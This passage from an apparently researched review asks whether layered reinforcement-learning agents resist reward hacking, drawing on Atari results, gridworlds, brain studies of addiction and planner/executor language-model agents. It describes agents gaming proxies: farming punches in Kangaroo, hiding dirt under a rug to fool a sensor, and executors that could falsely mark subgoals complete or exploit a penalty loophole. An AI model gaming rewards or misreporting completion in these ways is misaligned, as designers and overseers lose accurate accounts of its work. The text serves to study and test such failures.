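After the combined training, Ye and colleagues trained the neural policy further by itself on the ordinary game. This agent scored 131,842, the highest Kangaroo score in the paper. They didn't report which floors it reached, so the published results don't show whether it was rescuing the joey or had found a better place to punch.

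### Donkey Kong, Seaquest and continuous controls

In Donkey Kong, the player climbs past rolling barrels to reach a princess. The combined agent scored 33,657 and flat PPO scored 4,536. The logic manager alone scored 905, and the learned manager scored lowest, at 418. Here too, layers without rules did not help. The paper gives only scores for this game, so it isn't clear how often any agent reached the princess.

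The method did not help at first in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies, collects divers and must surface for oxygen. The combined agent scored 2,812, against 3,247 for flat PPO. Training on the logic manager's experience lowered DQN's score from 3,259 to 1,966 and C51's from 4,381 to 2,774. The neural policy passed flat PPO only after further training, scoring 4,759. The rules are themselves a proxy for what the designer wants, and Ye and colleagues suggest that their rules or options for this game may have been poor. They also warn that badly designed rules can lead an agent to follow a flawed path rigidly, and that later training may struggle to undo this.

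The researchers also tried versions of two games with continuous actions in place of a fixed set of moves.

| Agent | Kangaroo, continuous | Donkey Kong, continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Flat PPO | 1,785 | 3,836 |
| Learned neural manager | 19,854 | 991 |
| Logic manager | 557 | 542 |
| Logic manager with neural policy | 84,665 | 10,818 |

The learned manager scored 11 times as high as flat PPO in Kangaroo, but this may not show that layers work without rules. The paper does not report the floors reached for this version, and the learned manager may simply have been better at punching. The two flat PPO agents that punched in the corner of the standard game scored over 14,000. The learned manager's scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18,586, almost as large as its average. In Donkey Kong, flat PPO scored nearly four times as high as the learned manager.

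### How far to trust the result

This is one experiment by one group on three games. The floor results come from five training runs per agent, with six games per run. If all six games from a run go the same way, zero out of 30 games amounts to zero out of five runs. A method that produces a climbing agent in 45% of runs would still fail in all five about one time in 20.

The scores are also noisy. The combined agent averages 5,351 in Kangaroo, with a standard deviation of 4,132. Another table in the same paper gives the logic manager a score of 1,701 instead of 2,238.

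The layered agents also had more practice. The options were trained with the same settings as the main agents, including 40 million steps, so an agent with several options drew on several times as much experience as flat PPO, some of it in games that the researchers had made easier. The extra practice doesn't explain the learned manager's failure to climb, which is the most useful result for judging layers, because the manager had that practice too if it used the same options.

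### Other head-to-head tests

Ye and colleagues' study seems to be the only published one that tests layered and flat agents on a reward known to be gameable and measures the goal separately. A few other studies test whether layered agents escape easy rewards.

*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test. It introduced h-DQN, in which a manager and a worker divide the rewards in the usual way. The researchers first tried the idea without neural networks, on a row of six states. The agent starts in state 2, and the episode ends when it reaches state 1. The reward is then 1 if the agent has visited state 6, and 0.01 if it hasn't. Moving left always works, but moving right works half the time and otherwise takes the agent left.

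Ordinary Q-learning converged to a reward of 0.01, while the layered agent averaged about 0.13. An agent that always tries to move right reaches state 6 before state 1 one time in five, so the best possible average is about 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.21. The layered agent therefore earned much more than the flat one but less than the best policy would. It also earned a pseudo-reward for reaching whichever state it had chosen as a goal, and the flat agent had nothing similar to encourage exploration.

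h-DQN scored about 400 in Montezuma's Revenge by fetching a key and opening a door, while DQN scored 0. Kulkarni and colleagues had built an object detector to supply goals such as the key and the ladders, but they did not give the detector to a flat agent.

These older methods did badly in Kangaroo. Ye and colleagues found no public code for h-DQN and built their own version, which scored 322 at its peak in training. Option-critic, which learns its options from the task reward alone, averaged 61. Neither score shows that the method resists gaming, because an agent that has barely learned to play can't farm punches either. A fair test should therefore check that each agent is competent, for instance on a version of the game without the trap.

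In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained flat and layered agents, each with and without the options' rewards. For the flat agent with both kinds of reward, they searched for the best mix.

In the TreasureDash task, the agent has 40 steps in a hallway. Taking the stairs is worth 20 points and ends the episode, and each piece of gold is worth 1. An agent that only collects gold gets 20 points, as does one that goes straight to the stairs. The best plan is to collect eight pieces and then take the stairs, for a total of 28. The layered agent with option rewards scored close to 28, while the other three agents scored between 20 and 23. In a G-shaped maze where the agent has to move away from the goal before approaching it, the same layered agent succeeded about 70% of the time and the others never did.

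Neither layers alone nor option rewards alone did better than a flat agent. Henaff and colleagues offer an explanation from the dungeon game NetHack, where one option was rewarded for gaining health. Adding that reward to a flat agent's score discouraged it from fighting, since fights reduce health. A layered agent can keep the two aims separate and switch between them.

The researchers also tested a layered agent without hand-written option rewards. One option learned from the task reward. The others earned reward for visiting states from which a separate network could guess which option was running, so each learned to go somewhere different. In TreasureDash and a zombie-fighting game, this agent learned more slowly than the version with hand-written rewards but reached similar performance. This result is the best evidence that layers can get an agent out of a trap without the designer's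 hints, though no flat agent received the automatic rewards.

The reward matched the goal in these tasks, so the experiments show better exploration rather than resistance to a faulty proxy. They support only the weak form of claim 3.

The Horcrux experiment, by contrast, had no flat agent. Sahoo and Junkin used modules in the style of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and tested them on 50 samples. Reward hacking was most frequent when the system split a task into about four to eight steps, so a little decomposition seemed to increase it. Sahoo and Junkin acknowledge that the link between the number of steps and hacking is only a correlation.

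### Goals that fail in new surroundings

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *goal misgeneralization*, the agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first explicit examples in deep reinforcement learning. It lists as an open question which proxy goals agents are most likely to learn. Few studies compare layered and flat agents on this problem.

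*On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (2024) comes close to such a test. In one test of trained agents, the flat agent solved an L-shaped maze 90% of the time but took about twice as many steps as the layered agent. The flat agent never solved an S-shaped maze. The paper suggests that the layered agent had learned to pay more attention to what it saw, and warns that an agent can learn to follow a guiding reward blindly instead of looking for the target. The results are encouraging for layered agents, but the flat agent's failure in the S-shaped maze may reflect a loss of skill rather than pursuit of the wrong goal.

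Agents that propose their own subgoals could also filter them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that using an estimator to reject bad targets reduces goal misgeneralization. The estimator judges whether the agent can reach a target, so it should help with impossible subgoals, but it would help less with the coin's square in the two-room task, which is easy to reach.

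### Remedies without layers

A test should also compare the layered design with ways of making a flat agent safer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups structural remedies into three families, none of which is layered goals: making rewards more detailed, limiting how far optimization can go, and updating the evaluator as the agent learns.

*Constrained learning* lets an agent pursue its reward only while some measured cost stays low. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a version of this on a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The agent can vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, or hide it under a rug. The proxy is a sensor's count of squares that don't look dirty, and the true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

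| | Flat agent | Flat agent with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| True reward, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |

The penalty applied to covering dirt and to holding undelivered dirt when the episode ended. In this grid, the proxy's total gain equals the true reward plus the number of penalized events. If a designer ends the episode or blocks further gaming after K such events, the true reward can't fall more than K below the proxy's gain. This guarantee is much stronger than any shown for a layered agent. It holds because Osei knew every way to game the sensor and could write a penalty for each.

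The comparison also fails the equal-information requirement. The penalized agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the plain agent didn't get. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back toward the plain agent's. The demonstrations therefore account for much of the penalized agent's gain in true reward. Osei reports that the final agent still ended its episode holding one patch it never delivered.

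*IR³* (2026) describes a version for language models in which the penalty automatically grows while estimated reward hacking is above a ceiling and relaxes when the estimate falls below it. If the estimate misses a new kind of hacking, the penalty relaxes even though the hacking continues.

Other methods need no list of exploits. Laidlaw and colleagues' own remedy keeps an agent close to a trusted base policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent against the worst true reward that is still consistent with the proxy. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy. Measure both in standard deviations from the base policy's average. The agent's true reward then exceeds the base policy's by at least

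r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − P²),

where P is the agent's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the base policy's. With r = 0.6, P = 2 and χ² = 5, the guaranteed gain is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If the agent earns the same proxy reward by behaving much more strangely, so that χ² is 20, the figure is 1.2 − 3.2 = −2, and the true reward may be well below the base policy's. The guarantee covers only agents that stay within situations the base policy also visits. In five environments, agents trained this way had better worst-case returns than agents trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

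*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) compares remedies for reward hacking using five flat algorithms. Constraints on behaviour reduced the frequency of hacking by 28.1% and lowered performance by 5.7%. Adversarial training reduced hacking by 47.8% and lowered performance by 8.4%. Combining the remedies reduced hacking by 54.6% and lowered performance by 9.1%. The researchers expect worse trade-offs outside simulation. These results still provide a baseline for judging a layered agent, but no layered agent has been through the same tests.

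Osei's grid would suit the missing experiment because it has a proxy that flat agents game, a separate true reward, and a network small enough to train many times. A tester could add a manager that learns from the sensor and chooses which square the worker should visit and whether it should vacuum or cover the dirt there. The manager, the flat agent, and a flat agent with the same intermediate rewards would all get the same demonstrations, or none. The sensor's count rises by one whether the dirt is in the vacuum or under a rug, and covering the dirt saves a trip to the bin, so a manager with no other information would probably learn to tell the worker to cover it.

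## Reading the evidence from the brain

The human brain, the best-known layered agent, can serve as a case study, although nobody can compare it with a version without layers. If the brain pursues goals in levels, addiction and similar failures indicate what layers don't prevent, and self-control may be an example of a higher level correcting a lower one.

### Are the brain's goals layered?

People seem to plan in layers. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, worked out mathematically the best way to divide a set of tasks into subtasks. Four experiments suggested that people find such divisions on their own.

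It is less clear how the brain does this. Most proposals involve the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. In 2003 Etienne Koechlin and colleagues proposed that control passes from the front of this region to the back. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review, illustrates the idea with a doorbell. When your own bell rings, you open the door. At a friend's house, you leave it to your friend, because the context has changed the right response. If your friend asked you earlier to answer the door, that instruction overrides the context. In Koechlin's model, areas further forward handle information from longer ago and select among the responses that areas behind them can produce.

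David Badre and Mark D'Esposito define the levels by how abstract a rule is. *Reward-related choices determine information timing and flow across macaque lateral prefrontal cortex* describes an experiment in which they varied how many factors people had to combine before responding. The more factors there were, the further forward the related brain activity was. Patients with stroke damage near the front had trouble with the more abstract rules, while damage further back affected both simple and abstract rules. We would expect this if abstract rules can act only through the levels below them.

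Nee and D'Esposito (2016), in *The hierarchical organization of the lateral prefrontal cortex*, also found a gradient of abstraction, but judging by the connections between areas, the top of the hierarchy was in the middle of the region instead of at the front. The gradient may look smooth partly because studies average many brains together. In detailed scans of ten people, prefrontal networks formed interleaved patches with sharp boundaries (*Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*). Task difficulty is also a simpler explanation for some of the scans, because many frontal areas become more active when almost any task gets harder (*Response of the multiple-demand network during simple stimulus discriminations*), and abstract rules are usually harder to follow.

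*Hierarchically organized behavior and its neural foundations* (Botvinick, Niv and Barto, 2009) suggested how the parts of a hierarchical learner might correspond to parts of the brain.

| Part of the learner | Proposed location |
|---|---|
| A record of which option is running | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and nearby frontal areas |
| Each option's policy | Dorsolateral striatum, deep in the brain |
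| Each option's estimates of value | Orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes |
| The signal that corrects those estimates | Dopamine neurons in the midbrain |

Some recordings fit this scheme. In rats, different neurons in the dorsolateral striatum fire during the same grooming movement depending on whether the rat makes it alone or as part of a longer sequence. A separate policy for each option would produce that pattern. But the table lists hypotheses, and the most useful one to test here is that the brain has pseudo-rewards.

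### The package that jumps

Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple video game to look for pseudo-rewards. Players used a joystick to drive a truck, first picking up a package (the subgoal) and then delivering it to a house (the goal). On some trials the package jumped to a new position, chosen to keep the total driving distance the same.

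Suppose the package is 4 steps from the truck and 4 steps from the house, and it jumps to a point 6 steps from the truck and 2 from the house. With a discount factor of 0.9, which the researchers used in their model, the delivery is worth 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, both before and after the jump. A flat learner rewarded only for deliveries therefore has no *prediction error*, the difference between what a learner predicted and what it now expects. But a worker with a pseudo-reward of 1 for reaching the package has a negative prediction error, because the value of its subgoal has dropped from 0.9⁴ to 0.9⁶, or from about 0.66 to 0.53.

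The researchers compared these jumps with others that moved the package but left both distances unchanged. In scalp recordings of electrical activity from nine players, jumps that moved the package away from the truck produced a more negative voltage, similar to the brain's usual response to bad news about a reward. In brain scans of 30 other players, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, increased with the size of the setback. When a third group of 14 players saw the package jump closer to the truck, activity increased in the right nucleus accumbens, which often responds to unexpectedly good rewards.

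These signals could also occur if players enjoyed picking up packages, because the pickup would then be an ordinary reward and a flat learner would respond to it too. The researchers therefore asked 22 people to choose between two packages. The total distance strongly affected their choices, while the distance to the package had no detectable effect. If the pickup had been rewarding in itself, people should have preferred the nearer package.

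This choice test bears on layered agents more directly than the scans do. Dietterich kept pseudo-rewards out of the manager's values so that the manager would not choose subtasks for their bonuses. People in this game seem to do something similar, since their brains track progress toward the package, but they give the package no extra value when choosing a route. It is unclear how the brain keeps pseudo-reward separate from reward, and Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues note that it needs some way to do so if dopamine carries both kinds of prediction error.

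A follow-up study by Ribas-Fernandes, Shahnazian and colleagues, *Subgoal- and Goal-related Reward Prediction Errors in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, weakened the case for pseudo-rewards. They scanned 30 people while the package jumped closer. Activity also rose for these improvements in the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the area that had responded to setbacks. A reward signal has to distinguish better from worse, so this response looks more like surprise about the subgoal. The nucleus accumbens didn't respond this time.

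In a second experiment, with 40 people, the jumps changed both the distance to the package and the total distance at once. The researchers expected a response to each change but found one only for the total distance. They suggest that people attend to one level at a time, though the experiment may also have been too weak to separate the two signals. An earlier study by Carlos Diuk and colleagues did find simultaneous signals for two levels, in the ventral striatum, when separate cues gave information about each level.

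There is therefore good evidence that the brain tracks subgoals, but weaker evidence that it rewards itself for reaching them. None of the experiments tested resistance to gaming, because players had no way to fake a pickup. The players had also practised the game beforehand, so the experiments don't show whether these signals train behavior the way a pseudo-reward trains a worker.

### Goals as set points

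In both of the following theories, the brain's goals are states to reach, so there is a point at which it can stop.

Giovanni Pezzulo, Francesco Rigoli and Karl Friston published a theory of *hierarchical active inference* in 2018. In active inference, the brain predicts what it will sense and acts to make the predictions come true. A goal is one of these predictions, so someone who expects to be warm and feels cold will put on a coat. In the hierarchical version, a broad goal such as staying healthy leads to narrower ones such as cooking dinner, and these lead to movements. A second, motivational hierarchy sets the *precision* of each goal, meaning how much weight it gets in the current situation. Hunger raises the precision of goals that involve food.

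This is close to Powers's hierarchy of control loops, with precision playing roughly the role of gain, so it has a similar weakness. Giving a goal more weight doesn't make the measurement it relies on more accurate.

Critics of active inference have long asked why an agent that wants its predictions to come true doesn't sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. That would be proxy gaming, with accurate prediction as the proxy and survival as the goal. Friston and others reply that living things expect to be fed and to move around, and a dark room soon violates those expectations. The reply works for animals, which inherit suitable expectations. In an artificial agent, the designer would have to supply them, so the theory doesn't solve the problem of choosing the top-level goal.

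Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield asked in 2019 where value comes from. An artificial learner gets its reward from a designer, but nothing in the natural world assigns rewards to animals. They proposed that animals track their current and desired states on several dimensions, and value whatever brings the two closer. This extends the idea of drive from food and warmth to goals that people adopt, such as passing an exam. For example, £100 is worth a lot to someone who is £100 short of a rental deposit, and less to the same person once the deposit is paid.

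Their account explains why value depends on context, which is hard to explain with a fixed reward for each object. But it raises the question of what sets the desired states. Hunger has a biological target, but if someone wants to be richer than the neighbours, the target rises whenever the neighbours get richer. Such a person can end up maximizing wealth, like the manager that kept raising its worker's sales quota.

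### How a drug can mislead a hierarchy

Dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a reward is better than expected, and the bursts strengthen whatever the animal has just done. On this view, dopamine signals a prediction error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) calls the idea one of the most influential in neuroscience, though "not without controversy".

John and colleagues list addiction as a proxy failure in which learning is the goal and dopamine bursts are the proxy. Food produces a burst only while it is better than predicted. A drug such as cocaine raises dopamine directly, so the brain keeps receiving the "better than expected" signal even when the drug provides no benefit.

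This explains why people might overvalue a drug, but not why they keep taking it while saying they want to stop. In experiments, people with addictions work hard for a drug that they rate as worth little. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) uses a decision hierarchy to explain this contradiction.

In their model, the top level evaluates a whole plan, such as getting the drug, and lower levels evaluate the steps, down to single movements. The top level learns quickly because it treats the plan as one step. To speed up learning below, each level gets part of its training signal from the level above. When a level finishes the last step of a plan, its prediction error is

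error = value at the level above − its own value + D,

where D is the dopamine that the drug adds directly. For food, D is zero. Learning stops when the error reaches zero, which for food means that every level has the same value as the level above. For the drug, each level ends up D higher than the one above it.

In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, food is worth 10, and a later punishment takes away 16. Suppose there are four levels, the drug has the same value as food at the top level, and D is 4.

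| Level | Food | Drug | Food with punishment | Drug with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan | 10 | 10 | −6 | −6 |
| Main steps | 10 | 14 | −6 | −2 |
| Smaller steps | 10 | 18 | −6 | 2 |
| Movements | 10 | 22 | −6 | 6 |

With the punishment, the top level correctly rates the drug as harmful, while the bottom two levels still favor taking it. The model gives control to the level with the most certain estimates. The abstract levels' estimates are more certain at first because those levels learn faster, but the lower levels' estimates eventually become more certain because those levels represent the situation in more detail. Control therefore moves down the hierarchy with practice, to the levels that overvalue the drug most.

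The model fits several findings. Ingo Willuhn and colleagues measured dopamine in rats during three weeks of cocaine use. A drug cue soon triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum, which corresponds to the model's higher levels. The cue triggered release in the dorsolateral striatum, which corresponds to the lower levels, only after much more training. This later response did not develop when the researchers had damaged the ventral striatum on the same side of the brain, as expected if the lower levels learn from the higher ones.

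The model also explains why punishment deters animals that have just started taking a drug but not those that have taken it for a long time. Earlier dopamine-based models implied that punishment wouldn't work even at the start. Some also implied that a drug's value would keep growing, whereas in this model it eventually stops growing at each level of the hierarchy.

Keramati and Gutkin make a prediction that would be a stronger test. If a strong punishment starts to follow cocaine after long training, the cue should soon push dopamine below its baseline in the ventral striatum, while dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum should stay above baseline. The prediction assumes that the brain treats punishment as negative reward, which some researchers dispute. The published curves also come from a single simulated animal, and the model's hierarchy is built in rather than learned.

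If the model is right, it counts against claim 1, that higher levels detect and correct gaming by lower ones. The top level detects the problem and sends the right value down, but the drug adds an error at every link, so more levels make the problem worse. With ten levels and the same D, the bottom level would overvalue the drug by 36 instead of 12. In the model, the links that let higher levels teach lower ones also spread the error, which stopped accumulating when the researchers cut those links in their simulation.

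The table suggests that a reviewer could check artificial agents whose levels share values in this way by comparing the value each level assigns to the same behavior over the same period. The values agree for food but not for the drug, so a gap that widens toward the bottom suggests a fault in the links between levels. The check can't detect a mistake in the top-level goal, because every level would inherit it equally. The model also suggests that giving control to the most confident level is risky, because a level can be very confident in a value it learned from a corrupted signal.

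### When higher goals win

Higher levels sometimes restrain lower ones. In 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters' brains while they chose between foods they had already rated for taste and health. Activity in a brain area that tracks value reflected both ratings in dieters who often turned down tasty but unhealthy food, but only taste in those who gave in more often. Successful restraint went with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where Botvinick and colleagues propose that the brain keeps track of the current option.

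Scans can't show that this activity caused the restraint, but a 2010 experiment by Bernd Figner and colleagues comes closer. They used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex, and people then more often chose a smaller immediate payment over a larger later one. The pulses didn't change how attractive people said the payments were, so the disruption seems to have weakened their ability to act on a judgment they still held. Disrupting the right side didn't have this effect.

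The two studies suggest two kinds of correction. The dieters' higher goals seem to have changed the value of the food, while the people choosing payments seem to have overridden a temptation whose value stayed the same. In *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, Koszeghy and Passecker (2026) similarly propose that the prefrontal cortex can switch habits quickly through direct connections or change them slowly through learning that involves dopamine. An artificial manager can likewise stop using a worker that games its subgoal or change what the worker learns.

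Relapse shows why the difference matters. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, therapy or forced abstinence can return control to the higher levels, but the lower levels keep the high value they learned for the drug. Stress or another dose can then bring the old behavior back. A designer who adds a rule against calling a faulty worker has the same problem, because the worker will behave as before if anything calls it despite the rule.

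Addiction may also damage the top level. *From Synaptic Plasticity to Neurotoxicity*, a review, describes damage to prefrontal control as part of addiction, with impaired decision-making and self-monitoring. Keramati and Gutkin's model leaves this out. If the review is right, then in some cases where a sound higher level seems to lose control, the drug has weakened that level. A designer should therefore also check whether a worker's actions can change its manager.

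Strong self-control doesn't guarantee that the higher goal is good. A person with anorexia can override hunger for months in pursuit of a target weight. The lower-level signal is right, and the higher level does the damage by suppressing it. This counts against claim 4, that layering repairs a badly chosen top-level goal.

### Maximizing reward or keeping a balance

In *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, a commentary on John and colleagues' article, the economist Pier Luigi Sacco (2024) objects to treating people as reward maximizers. He argues that the body's real goal is survival and health, and that the brain serves it through *allostasis*, which means predicting needs before they arise and continually adjusting set points to keep the long-term burden on the body low. On this view, the brain balances many needs at once, and economists who describe people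 as maximizing pleasure or utility have mistaken a proxy for the goal.

Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, argues the opposite, that survival and evolution require organisms to maximize reward. He argues that dopamine drives animals toward better and better rewards. Suppose an animal expects a reward of 5 and gets 8. The prediction error is 3, and the animal learns to expect 8. The next reward of 8 produces no error, so it takes a reward of 11 to produce the same dopamine burst again.

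The two positions are closer than they sound. Keramati and Gutkin proved in earlier work that if reward is a fall in drive, an agent that maximizes reward also keeps its body near its set points. Sacco's objection then applies to measuring reward as pleasure or money, rather than to maximizing itself. But the proof doesn't cover an animal that seeks the dopamine bursts themselves, and no amount of them would be enough for such an animal.

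Observing behavior may not be enough to tell whether set points actually move. Yoshida and colleagues point out that an agent with fixed set points can appear to adjust them because it has learned to act before a need arises.

Allostasis also doesn't protect people from gaming. Sacco's own main example is the sale of highly addictive products, which exploit the brain's learning signal. If he is right that the brain works by set points, a system with many set points and a long evolutionary history is still easy to exploit, which weakens claim 2, that holding a target creates less pressure to game than maximizing does. George Koob and Michel Le Moal have also proposed that repeated drug use shifts the brain's set point for reward, so that a person eventually needs the drug just to feel normal.

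### How far the comparison carries

Natural selection tested the brain's proxies over a very long time. Sweetness was a good sign of useful food for animals that rarely found much sugar, and those that followed it tended to survive. Sacco argues that such signals fail now because the modern economy can manufacture them cheaply. An artificial agent's proxies have usually had far less testing, and they may also fail when someone uses the agent in a new setting. Friends, doctors and laws also help people restrain themselves, so not all human restraint comes from a hierarchy in the brain.

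The relevant parts of the brain may not form a hierarchy. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, argue that they do, with a goal-directed system choosing among single actions and habitual sequences. *A Computational Model of Dual Competition* (2018) instead describes two systems that learn side by side and jointly determine behavior. Addiction can also be explained without an error that grows from level to level. *The detrimental effects of emotional process dysregulation on decision-making in substance dependence* describes theories in which drugs make the brain's "wanting" system more sensitive, or produce unusually strong pleasure.

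Despite these doubts, addiction is still a counterexample to the idea that layers are enough to prevent gaming. This holds whichever theory of addiction is correct, as long as the brain is layered in some way. Self-control is weaker evidence in favor of layers, because a flat learner that values future rewards highly enough would also turn down the cake.

Engineers can test Keramati and Gutkin's mechanism before neuroscientists agree on it. They could build an agent whose levels learn from one another's values, add a small constant to the learning signal for one harmful behavior, and vary the number of levels. If the lowest level's error grows with each added level, the agent has the same fault as the one in Keramati and Gutkin's model of addiction.

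## Judging planner and executor systems in robots and language models

In many of today's layered agents, the goal that one layer passes to another is a readable sentence such as "find a knife", whereas nobody can read the goal that one part of a brain passes to another. A *planner*, usually a language model, acts as the manager and writes the subgoals. An *executor* acts as the worker and carries them out by typing commands, clicking on web pages or moving a robot's joints. The system also needs a *completion check* to decide when a subgoal is done, so that the planner can write the next one. This check can be a program, a second language model, a person or the executor's own report.

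The completion check plays the same role as the thermometer in the upper control loop. If an executor can pass the check without doing the work, the planner will proceed as though the work were done.

### One model at two levels

In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a single language model to be both planner and executor. On every turn, the model writes a decision to keep or switch its current subgoal, then the subgoal, then one action. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

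Finishing a task earns a reward of 10 and finishing a subgoal earns nothing, so the training method has to determine which decisions led to the reward. It keeps two estimates of the return, one for when the model picks a new subgoal and one for when it is pursuing a subgoal. Suppose the first estimate is 6 when the model picks "find a knife" and 8 when it moves on to its next subgoal. Ignoring discounting and later surprises, choosing "find a knife" gets a credit of 2. Each action gets credit based on whether it raised the second estimate, except that the last action before a new subgoal is compared with the first estimate, which links the two levels.

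The decision to keep or switch gets a credit of

(q − β) × (N − C),

where N is the estimated return from choosing a new subgoal and C is the estimated return from continuing with the old one. The value of q is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it didn't, and β is the probability it gave to switching. If N is 7, C is 6 and β is 0.2, switching gets a credit of 0.8 and keeping gets −0.2.

Peng and colleagues prove that, apart from errors in the estimates, HiPER pushes the model toward the same task reward that a flat agent would pursue. The layers therefore make learning more efficient without changing the training objective or correcting any faults in the task reward.

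With a 7-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded at 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO, the best flat method in the comparison. On WebShop, the figures were 83.3% and 75.2%. HiPER passed 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, while two other flat methods needed about 140.

In tests on a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters, Peng and colleagues also gave the flat methods HiPER's prompt, which asks for a subgoal on every turn. This comparison helps separate the causes of the gain.

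| Training method | Prompt | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 68.2% |
| PPO | With subgoals | 81.3% |
| GiGPO | Ordinary | 86.7% |
| GiGPO | With subgoals | 91.1% |
| HiPER, no penalty for keeping a subgoal | With subgoals | 76.6% |
| HiPER | With subgoals | 95.3% |

Writing subgoals helped both of these flat methods, although a third, GRPO, did slightly worse with them. HiPER normally subtracts a small penalty, 0.3 in its best run, on every turn when the model keeps its subgoal. This stops the model from using one subgoal for the whole task. Without the penalty (fifth row), HiPER did worse than ordinary PPO with the same prompt, so two-level credit assignment doesn't explain the gain by itself.

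That penalty is also a proxy. In one of the paper's sample runs, the model cools a cup and puts it in a cabinet in ten turns, keeping its subgoal on seven of them. Ignoring discounting, it earns 10 − 2.1 = 7.9. A model that took the same ten actions but claimed to switch every time would earn the full 10. Peng and colleagues report that switching became more frequent early in training and then leveled off before reaching every turn, so their models apparently didn't exploit this loophole.

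The same run shows why a switch to a new subgoal is poor evidence that the previous one was met. The first subgoal is "find and cool a cup", but the model abandons it as soon as it picks up the cup. Its next subgoal is to cool the cup and put it in a cabinet, and it abandons that one after cooling the cup. The task still succeeds, but a dashboard that counted each switch as a completed subgoal would have recorded the cup as cooled before the model reached the fridge. Peng and colleagues measured success and switching but not gaming.

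### An executor paid for each subgoal

*Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026) separates the planner and executor more fully. They share one base model, but each has its own *adapter*, a small set of added weights. The planner learns by imitating subgoals that a program extracted from GPT-4-Turbo's transcripts. The executor uses reinforcement learning, first on recorded runs and then while acting in the environment.

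The ALFWorld game gives a reward of 1 only when the whole task is finished. Park and Kwon also gave the executor a reward of 1 for each subgoal that a *trajectory parser*, a program that reads the record of the run, detected as complete. They did much the same in TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from recipes. In ScienceWorld, a game about simple experiments, they used the game's own progress score.

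The parser makes gaming possible. ALFWorld numbers its objects, and Park and Kwon note that picking the wrong one can make a task fail even when the action seems sensible. If a parser ignored the numbers, an executor could earn its reward by fetching the nearest book. It would learn to find the right one only if the reward for the whole task were large enough.

After training, the executor judges when a subgoal is complete by writing "true" or "false" with each action, and "true" returns control to the planner. The planner has other evidence, because it receives a list of the executor's commands and the game's latest description of the scene. But Park and Kwon keep the planner fixed while the executor learns online, so the planner can't learn to stop issuing a subgoal that the executor has found a way to fake.

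Most of Multi²'s gain over flat training has little to do with layers. With a model of 3 billion parameters, Multi² scored 60.68% on familiar ScienceWorld tasks and 61.43% on familiar ALFWorld tasks, while a flat agent trained with GRPO scored 18.11% and 7.50%. When Park and Kwon gave a flat agent their own training method, it scored 56.02% on ScienceWorld, so layering added less than 5 points there.

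Three layered versions scored below the flat agent. One, in which the planner and the executor shared an adapter, scored 45.57%, more than 10 points lower. In the other two, the executor learned only by imitation.

Park and Kwon attributed only 2 of 54 failed ALFWorld runs on familiar tasks and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones to the planner's subgoals, and most of the rest to execution. They don't report how many of those runs included a subgoal that the executor wrongly marked as complete, which is the number a reviewer would most want. They also didn't test for gaming.

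### When the subgoals are wrong

Some completion checks are much harder to game. In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) gave a language model 50 sample runs of TextCraft and asked it to write two short programs, one to split a run into subgoals and one to check whether a subgoal is complete based on what the agent is carrying. They then used these programs to train a small manager and a small worker, without consulting the language model again. The layered agent succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 28% for a flat agent with the worker's design and training.

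A worker can't fake its inventory because the game tracks it, but the subgoal can still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to make a birch trapdoor, which takes six planks. A log yields four planks, so the agent needs two logs, but the first subgoal is to get only one. A worker that stops there passes an accurate check, but the agent starts the next subgoal one log short. The error is small, and the agent can recover by fetching another log.

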